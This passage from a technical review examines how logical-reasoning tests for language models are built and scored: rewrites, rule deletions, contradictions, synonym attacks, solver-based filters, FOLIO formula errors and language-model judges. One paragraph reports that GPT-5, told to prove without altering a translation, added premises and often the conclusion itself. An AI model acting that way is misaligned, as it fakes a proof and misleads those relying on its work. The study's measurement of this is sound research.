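The formula rewrites are sound, but a language model writes the new English sentences. To find out how often it changed the meaning, Zhou and colleagues drew a random sample of 360 of the 4,613 reported inconsistencies. GPT-5.4 compared the new sentences with their formulas and flagged 54 cases as possibly faulty. People then checked those 54 and found four in which the meaning had changed and one in which the program had misread the tested model's answer. These five false reports make up 1.4% of the sample, compared with the 38% that Cho and colleagues found for edits made directly to the text.

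However, nobody checked the other 306 cases by hand. If GPT-5.4 missed a change of meaning in 5% of them, there would be about 15 more false reports, and the rate would be nearly 6%. About 50 of its 54 warnings were unfounded, which suggests that it flagged cases too readily and so probably missed fewer changes than a stricter screener would have. Checking even 50 randomly chosen unflagged cases by hand would have given a direct estimate of how many it missed.

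A more serious limitation is that the audit compared each new sentence with the new formula, but not the original English with the original formula. If the original formula is a poor translation, the rewritten problem can match that formula and still have a different answer from the original text.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate renaming with an example about a text summarization model. The original premises state that this model is trained with machine learning algorithms and rule out every kind except supervised learning. The query, that supervised learning is used to train the summarization model, is therefore true. After the edit replaced the attributes and relations with symbols such as "Pre4", the tested model answered "unknown", which Zhou and colleagues count as a reasoning failure.

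The tested model was right both times. The formula for the premise about training states only that if the summarization model is trained with something, then that thing is a machine learning algorithm. No formula states that it is trained with anything. The renamed query is true only if there exists an algorithm of a certain kind with which the summarization model is trained. The premises would all be true even if there were no such algorithm, so the query doesn't follow. The tested model's output included this reason.

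Renaming is especially likely to expose such differences because it can replace most of the original sentences with literal translations of their formulas. Rewriting a single premise leaves the rest of the English unchanged, including anything the formulas don't capture. The 34% inconsistency rate for renaming attributes and relations may therefore include an unknown number of correct answers. The 1.4% estimate doesn't cover this kind of error.

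### Answers that are wrong both times

Consistency tests also miss errors when a model gives the same wrong answer to both versions, which happened in 14% to 22% of pairs. GPT-5.2, for example, answered consistently on 73.2% of pairs, but more than a fifth of those answers were wrong. Zhou and colleagues could measure this only because their datasets came with labels.

Ranking models by inconsistency alone can therefore be misleading. DeepSeek Reasoner gave different answers to 20.7% of pairs when asked to answer directly and 29.4% when asked to reason step by step. But with step-by-step reasoning, the share of pairs it got right both times also rose from 49.9% to 56.7%, and the share with the same wrong answer twice fell from 29.4% to 13.9%. When the prompt also included worked examples, the model was inconsistent on 20.5% of pairs, about the same as with direct answers, but it was right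 both times on 69.8%.

A model that answered "unknown" to everything would have an inconsistency rate of zero. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing several rewritten versions of each problem, which would catch more unstable answers but would still miss this model. Detecting a model that ignores the context requires edits that change the correct answer.

### Missing rules and inserted contradictions

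*Less Is More for Multi-Step Logical Reasoning of LLM Generalisation* (Bao and Fu, 2025) combines both kinds of edit. It is the original version of *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, whose rule deletions are described above. Bao and Fu trained BERT and two small language models, Qwen2-1.5B and TinyLlama, on 80 generated problems with four true/false queries each, then tested the models on problems with a deleted rule, an inserted contradiction or equivalent rewrites.

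In their example, Anne is green or blue, and both green and blue people are cold. Cold people are rough, rough people are young, and young people are nice. Anne is therefore cold, rough, young and nice. The models were nearly always right after a single equivalent rewrite, but deleting an essential rule cut their accuracy from 100% to between 25% and 29.5%. When a contradiction was inserted, accuracy was 0% for all three models.

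The 0% accuracy depends on how Bao and Fu label contradictory problems. In their example, the added fact is that Anne is either not cold or not nice, which conflicts with the rules. Under their convention, reasoning must stop as soon as a contradiction appears, and every query then counts as false. Since there are only two possible answers, 0% accuracy means the models answered "true" every time.

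Other conventions for contradictory premises would score the same answers differently. A classical solver that stops once it has proved the query would label all four queries true, and forward chaining would derive that Anne is cold, rough, young and nice. The models would score 100% by either standard. Under a convention with a separate "paradox" label, "false" would be no more correct than "true". The experiment shows that the models did not react to the contradiction, but the size of the drop depends on the labeling rule. Bao and Fu acknowledge that other ways of handling contradictions are possible and leave them for future work.

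The result for deleted rules does not depend on that convention, but it may have a simpler explanation than failed deduction. In the printed base problem, the correct answer to all four queries is "true". If the other training problems are similar, the training data contained no false queries, and the models could have learned to answer "true" regardless of the context. Such a model would score 100% on the original problems, redundant deletions and all equivalent rewrites. It would score 0% on contradictions and 25% on deletions that left only one of the four queries true.

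Bao and Fu first reported exactly these scores for all three models. In the revised results, which differ slightly, BERT scored 29.5% after essential deletions and Qwen2 scored 64.5% on problems with two to five rewrites at once, so these models did not answer "true" every time. Still, showing whether the models had learned to use the rules would require a training set with as many false queries as true ones. GPT-4o, which had no such training, answered 56.0% of the contradiction queries as the convention requires, and the smaller Gemma-3-4B answered 43.9%.

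Bao and Fu also tried to confirm a sample of 187 labels with Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean confirmed 104 of the 105 "true" labels, but none of the 20 "false" labels from problems with an essential rule missing. Those labels rely on the closed-world assumption, which treats a statement as false if it can't be proved, whereas Lean requires a proof that the statement is false. A label known by construction is therefore correct only under a given convention, and a checker that uses a different one may be unable to confirm it.

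### Training for invariance and for sensitivity

In the revised study, Bao and Fu also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to be consistent by teaching it to look for contradictions before reasoning. Its training included pairs of responses in which the preferred one detected the contradiction and stopped. Afterward, the model correctly answered all test problems with a missing rule or a contradiction.

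They then added a penalty for treating equivalent rules differently. The model processed the same chain of reasoning twice, once with the original rules and once with rewritten ones, and the penalty grew with the difference between its predicted probabilities. Accuracy fell to 59% on problems with a missing rule, as mentioned earlier, and to 34.4% on problems with a contradiction. The average of the two, which measures sensitivity to real changes, fell from 1.0 to 0.47.

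This could happen because the model was penalized for responding differently to two sets of rules, and the easiest way to respond identically is to rely less on the rules. A model whose responses didn't depend on the rules would receive no penalty. Nothing in this stage of training rewarded the model for detecting that a rule was missing.

In the final stage, rewarding the model for matching a solver's answers brought its accuracy on both kinds of changed problem back to 100%. For contradictions, the solver's answers follow Bao and Fu's rule that every query is false, so the model learned this convention as well as the logic.

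As the model recovered, its accuracy on problems with several equivalent rewrites at once fell from 99.3% to 77.3%, which Bao and Fu attribute to its small size. On a test consisting only of equivalent rewrites, the model would therefore have scored higher before the final stage, when it still missed about half of the edits that changed the correct answer.

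## Where the text and the formula come apart

A symbolic solver checks formulas, while the victim model is given sentences, so the solver's verdict can be correct for the formula but wrong for the text if the two don't match. In RuleTaker they match because a program generated both, but an attack can change that by introducing a word that the program never used. Ordinary entailment datasets such as SNLI have no formulas, so a person or a language model has to write them, and these may not match the text either.

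### Does "intelligent" mean "smart"?

Given the context "Mark is smart", "If Mark is smart then John is tall" and "Tall people are nice", the query "John is nice" is true. If an attack changes the first sentence to "Mark is intelligent", the solver treats "intelligent" as a new attribute that no rule mentions, so the query becomes false. Most English speakers would say it is still true.

This disagreement can raise or lower the relabeled success rate. It raises the rate when the victim treats the words as synonyms and still answers "true", because the solver's label makes this sensible answer an error. It lowers the rate when the victim fails to recognize the synonym and answers "false", because the solver's label makes that answer correct.

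For the synonym attacks that Gaskell and colleagues tested, the relabeled rate is more likely to be too low. The raw success rates were far higher, so when the solver's label flipped, the victim usually switched its answer too. Suppose that readers would reject a share *h* of these flips because the new word means the same as the old one, and that *h* is the same whether or not the victim switched. Judged by readers' labels, the success rate would be

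relabeled rate + *h* · (raw rate − relabeled rate).

| Share of flips that readers would reject (*h*) | TextFooler | HotFlip variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 22% |
| 10% | 17% | 27% |
| 50% | 47% | 51% |
| 100% | 84% | 81% |

The top row uses the solver's convention, and the bottom row uses the usual assumption that synonyms never change the answer. HotFlip remains the stronger attack unless *h* exceeds 79%.

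In the audit by Hauser and colleagues, judges accepted about 24% of TextFooler's swaps. If *h* is 24%, TextFooler's success rate on RuleTaker would be about 28%, nearly three times the solver-corrected figure but a third of the raw one. This estimate is rough because the share of accepted swaps could differ for RuleTaker's short sentences. A victim model may also switch its answer less often after a good synonym than after a bad one, which would lower the rate.

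The solver's labels are defensible because a word in RuleTaker means only what the facts and rules make it mean. In one context from Gaskell and colleagues, Fiona is blue and round, and round people are red, so Fiona is both blue and red. Such theories also use "nice" and "kind" as separate attributes. Training on them rewards a model for treating similar words as distinct, and "intelligent" is then one more separate attribute.

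This defense is weaker for a word from outside the dataset's vocabulary, because the victim was not trained on examples of such words. It is weaker still for a general-purpose language model that interprets "intelligent" as ordinary English. Researchers who test such a model should tell it that different words stand for unrelated attributes. Otherwise, an apparent error may only mean that the model and the solver follow different conventions.

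### Adding meaning axioms

Researchers can also give the solver the missing connection as an extra rule, called a meaning axiom. For example, "Whoever is intelligent is smart" becomes intelligent(X) → smart(X). With this axiom, the solver can infer from "Mark is intelligent" that Mark is smart, and so that John is tall and therefore nice, which means the label no longer flips.

The axiom has to point in the right direction. The following table shows the solver's verdict on "John is nice" when the attack edits either the fact or the rule about Mark:

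| Edited sentence | No axiom | Intelligent people are smart | Smart people are intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mark is intelligent" | False | True | False |
| "If Mark is intelligent then John is tall" | False | False | True |

With both axioms, the two words are interchangeable, so swapping them cannot change any label. If researchers added both axioms for every pair of words in an attack's thesaurus, they would again be assuming that synonyms preserve the answer, and the corrected rates would equal the raw ones. Someone therefore has to decide which pairs should get an axiom.

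Chains of axioms need particular care. "Cold" is close to "cool", and "cool" is close to "great", but few people would conclude that a cold person is great. Axioms can also connect attributes that the original theory keeps separate. If "nice" and "kind" are each interchangeable with "friendly", every rule about kind people also applies to nice people, which changes the labels of some unedited examples.

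Judging word pairs still takes less work than judging edited examples, because one decision covers every example that contains the pair. A cautious test designer would compute each label with and without the axioms, score the examples where the two labels agree, and report the others separately.

### What readers infer from ordinary sentences

In the instructions for SNLI, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors". A solver that had only the formulas for these two sentences would label the pair neutral. To prove the entailment, it would also need axioms stating that dogs are animals and that fields are outdoors. To prove that the first sentence contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", it would need the assumptions that the pets are the same dogs and that nothing runs and sits at the same time.

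A dictionary can supply the axiom about dogs, but the axiom that fields are outdoors is harder to supply because some sports fields are indoors. Readers accept the inference because it is usually right, whereas a classical solver requires it to hold in every situation. The solver labels too many pairs neutral if the axiom is left out, but draws false conclusions about indoor fields if it is included. MNLI's definition of entailment allows such everyday inferences, since it also accepts a hypothesis that is merely "appropriate" whenever the premise is true.

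Missing background knowledge can also make a filter useless without any visible sign. If the solver labels a pair neutral both before and after an edit, the filter detects no change and keeps the attack, even if the edit changed the correct label. Researchers can detect this problem by first checking that the solver reproduces the original label.

Even problems written for logic tests can rely on unstated knowledge. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) discusses a FOLIO problem whose premises give the place where an event was held and mention a win at that place. The conclusion is about a win at the event, so it follows only with an additional rule that connects wins at the place with the event.

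### Errors in FOLIO's formulas

FOLIO provides formulas for its English sentences, but many of the formulas are wrong. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) had two reviewers trained in logic check the 275 entries in FOLIO's validation set, made up of 73 groups of premises and 202 conclusions. They found errors in the formulas of 117 entries (42.5%). In 29 entries the formula was malformed, and in the other 88 it misrepresented the sentence.

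A group of about six premises counts as wrong if any one of its formulas is wrong, so the error rate per sentence is lower than the rate per group. Brunello and colleagues estimate the per-sentence rate at about 18%, assuming that each faulty group contains only one faulty sentence.

Some errors are tiny. In one problem, inactive club members chaperone "highSchoolDances" in one formula, while in another, whoever chaperones "highSchoolDance" is not a student at the school. A solver treats the two spellings as different names, just as it would "smart" and "intelligent", so it cannot conclude that inactive members are not students.

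Forty-nine entries, including some of the faulty ones, contained sentences with more than one defensible translation. For example, "Peter's pets are all either monkeys or birds" may or may not rule out a pet that is both.

When Brunello and colleagues ran Z3 on the original formulas, its result differed from the dataset's label 18% of the time. Most of these mismatches came from faulty formulas, although about 2% of the labels depended on background knowledge missing from the text. The reviewers corrected 17 labels, or 8.4% of the conclusions.

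Earlier checks found fewer errors. *LINC* (2023), which introduced a method for solving entailment problems with a language model and a prover, excluded 22 of the 204 examples in an earlier release. Eight had labels that contradicted their own formulas, and the others had unbalanced parentheses or the wrong number of formulas. Kim and colleagues found seven problems with contradictory premises and one with a wrong label. These were noticed because language models had proved both the conclusion and its negation. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists seven problems with annotation errors in the training set.

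Studies that edit FOLIO's formulas start with these errors in their data. If a typo in the formulas keeps the solver from combining two premises, deleting one of them cannot change the solver's result, even if it changes what follows from the English text.

### Translation by language models

A language model can write the missing formulas, but its accuracy depends heavily on the kind of text. Zheng and colleagues built MATP, a system that checks language models' reasoning. GPT-4o translates the premises, the conclusion and each reasoning step into first-order formulas, and the theorem prover Vampire tests whether each statement or its negation follows from the premises. The team applied MATP to ten models' responses to 1,083 problems.

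When Vampire could parse the formulas, its verdict on the conclusion matched the dataset's label for over 99% of problems in ProntoQA-OOD and ProofWriter, two datasets of generated sentences, and for 70.9% of problems in FOLIO, whose sentences were written by people. In FOLIO, 88.3% of individual premise translations were equivalent to the reference formulas. If errors were independent, only about 54% of problems with five premises would have every premise translated correctly. The verdicts matched more often than that partly because some translation errors do not affect whether the conclusion follows.

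MATP had GPT-4o try again whenever the verdict contradicted the dataset's label, up to three attempts in all. The 70.9% includes these retries, which a filter for edited examples could not use because an edited example has no trusted label. Zheng and colleagues also left out problems labeled "unknown", which a translation can get right by accident if it loses a connection between premises.

Newer models still make many translation mistakes. Brunello and colleagues gave three models the names and meanings of the predicates to use and compared their translations with the corrected FOLIO formulas. The best, Gemma 4 31B, was right on 74% of entries. It scored only 51% against the original formulas, so much of its apparent error rate there came from errors in the dataset.

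A translation can also repair a step that an edit has made invalid. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematical problems and had GPT-5.2 alter each step so that it no longer followed. A panel of three models judged 97.8% of the altered steps invalid, and people who checked a sample of 219 agreed with GPT-5.2's judgments 95.9% of the time. Eight systems then translated the original and altered steps into formal statements for the proof checker Lean, and a separate model tried to prove or refute each translation.

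If an invalid step becomes a provable statement when it is formalized, the translation has silently corrected the error. All four systems trained specifically for formalization did this often. Goedel, which was the best of them at preserving valid steps, had the highest rate of these corrections on the three hardest of the four datasets. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made them less often.

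In one example, an altered step assumed that 3^x = 5, and a system called Kimina declared *x* a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, so anything follows from the assumption, and the faulty step became provable. For the unaltered step, Kimina had correctly declared *x* a real number.

Cornish and colleagues repeated the test of the specialized systems with edits made by a simple program. The share of altered steps that Goedel turned into provable statements rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder datasets. The program sometimes left a step true, for example by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", so not all of these provable statements are silent corrections.

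These rates probably do not carry over to everyday text. Mathematics has standard definitions and Lean has a large library of them, whereas a translator has to invent predicates for a story about a school club. But silent correction would still let invalid attacks through an attack filter. If an edit deletes a necessary premise and the translator restores it, the solver returns an unchanged label and the filter keeps the attack.

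Kim and colleagues found a related problem with everyday premises. They had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean and then, in a separate stage, write a proof without changing the translation. Over three runs per problem, GPT-5 still added premises in 107 of 909 cases. In 59 of the 105 they analyzed, it added the conclusion itself as a premise. A symbolic solver in the second stage would prevent this because it cannot add premises. It would not catch DeepSeek-R1's errors, which were mostly in the translation.

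The design of FaithformBench also applies to RuleTaker, which can supply pairs of contexts with and without an essential sentence, with exact labels. Before relying on a translator for other text, researchers could use these pairs to measure how often it restores a missing premise.

Translations of everyday problems also fail by losing connections that the text contains. In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025) tested the method from *LINC*. A language model translates each problem ten times, Prover9 solves each translation, and the method returns the most common answer. The study used 81 FOLIO problems, each with a second version in which other researchers had replaced key nouns with implausible ones without changing the logic.

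With five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the solver method's accuracy changed by less than 5 percentage points between the two versions of the problems. When the same models answered directly, without a solver or written reasoning, accuracy fell by 11 to 41 points. But the solver method was right on only 60 to 70% of the original problems, compared with 88 to 93% when the models reasoned step by step in English. Its accuracy is stable partly because a translation error that does not depend on the nouns gives the same wrong answer in both versions. The correct label never changed in this test, so the results do not show whether the method would detect an edit that flips the label.

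Many of the errors were unnecessary "uncertain" verdicts. If a translation uses "CuteDog" in one premise and "Dog" in another, the solver cannot infer that cute dogs are dogs. Bansal and colleagues also sent Prover9's error messages back to the model to repair malformed formulas. More translations ran, but accuracy fell because the repaired formulas contained more semantic errors.

### How translation errors contaminate a filtered set

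Even a small error rate matters when most apparent successes are invalid. In the earlier invented case, 820 of 1,000 attacks were raw successes, of which 80 were real errors and 740 were correct answers to changed labels. Suppose the solver's verdict on whether the label changed is wrong with the same probability for both groups. The filter then keeps the following successes:

| Wrong verdicts | Real errors kept | Invalid attacks kept | Invalid share of kept successes | Filtered success rate (share of all attacks) |
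|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 0 | 0% | 8% |
| 1% | 79 | 7 | 9% | 9% |
| 5% | 76 | 37 | 33% | 11% |
| 10% | 72 | 74 | 51% | 15% |
| 29% | 57 | 215 | 79% | 27% |

The last row uses MATP's rate of mismatched verdicts on FOLIO. In general, if a share *f* of the raw successes is invalid and the verdict is wrong with probability *e*, the invalid share after filtering is

*f* · *e* / [*f* · *e* + (1 − *f*) · (1 − *e*)].

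Here *f* is 740/820, or 90%. If only half of the raw successes were invalid, a 5% error rate would leave just 5% of the filtered set invalid. Filtering is therefore least reliable for attacks with the highest share of invalid successes.

The direction of the translator's errors also matters. Suppose a translator restores the missing premise in 10% of label-flipping edits but makes no other mistakes. The filter keeps all 80 real errors along with 74 invalid attacks, and the filtered rate nearly doubles to 15%. If the translator instead loses a connection in 10% of the label-preserving edits, the filter discards eight real errors and keeps no invalid attacks, and the rate falls to 7%. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a single figure for translation accuracy, so they should measure the two error rates separately.

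Translating the original text once and then editing its formulas would avoid some of these errors, because the translator never receives the edited text and so cannot repair it. This works for deletions, but a word swap still requires deciding whether the new word needs a new predicate.

### Language models as filters

Instead of using formulas, researchers can ask a language model whether an edit preserved the answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, from August 2026, did this for edited school mathematics problems. For four of its seven types of edit, a language model had to confirm that the new text entails the original. A model acting as a judge also checked most types, for example to confirm that added sentences were irrelevant. Together with simpler checks, such as whether the numbers were unchanged, these filters accepted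 4,473 of 5,673 candidates. The study did not compare a sample of the decisions with human judgments, but recommends this for future work.

In entailment datasets, a filter that tests entailment in only one direction would miss some edits that change the label. In the earlier example about Mia's pet, narrowing "mammal" to "poodle" would pass, even though it changes the label from neutral to entailment. A filter that requires entailment in both directions would reject this edit, provided the model judges both correctly.

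The larger problem is that gpt-4o-mini was both one of the four models tested in the August study and the judge that scored all four models' responses to unanswerable questions. On questions with impossible premises, three models scored 7 to 8%, while phi4-mini, the least accurate on the original problems, scored 47%. This gap could reflect a real difference between the models or the way the judge scored the responses, and there is no way to tell without human labels.

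In the extreme case, the judge in an attack filter gives the same answers as the victim. When the victim wrongly changes its answer, the judge also marks the correct label as changed, so the filter discards the example, and when the victim wrongly keeps its answer, the judge marks the label as unchanged. Both the filtered and the relabeled success rates are therefore zero, however badly the victim reasons.

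Partial overlap has a milder effect. If the judge shared 60% of the victim's 80 real errors in the invented case and was otherwise perfect, the filtered rate would fall from 8% to 3.2%. Independent errors by the judge would usually raise the rate instead, as in the table above. Choosing a judge from a different developer may reduce the overlap, but models trained on similar text can still share weaknesses.

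Two studies suggest that a model's judgment should not be final. In one, Zheng and colleagues compared MATP with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as direct judges of whether individual reasoning steps were true, false or unknown. On FOLIO, MATP's average F1 score across the three labels was 84%, compared with 45% for GPT-4o and 38% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o also did MATP's translations, so the same model was much more reliable when it translated and left the deduction to a prover, Vampire. The comparison favors MATP because it covered only problems that Vampire could process.

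Judges can miss translation errors too. In one problem that Kim and colleagues describe, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores and then proved the wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.5, which was checking the translations, missed the error.

Brunello and colleagues used a model judge to decide what people should check first. Gemma 4 31B reviewed each FOLIO formula, proposed a correction where it saw a mistake, and marked the formula as correct, incorrect or uncertain. It marked about half of all entries as correct, and more than 97% of those were. It marked only about 3% of the correct formulas as incorrect. In a simulation, a perfect reviewer who started with the entries marked uncertain or incorrect raised the dataset's accuracy to 90% after checking 20% of it, compared with 76% when checking the original formulas in random order. Researchers could also use only the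 formulas that the judge accepted, but Brunello and colleagues warn that this may remove the most difficult examples, which are often the most useful for testing reasoning.
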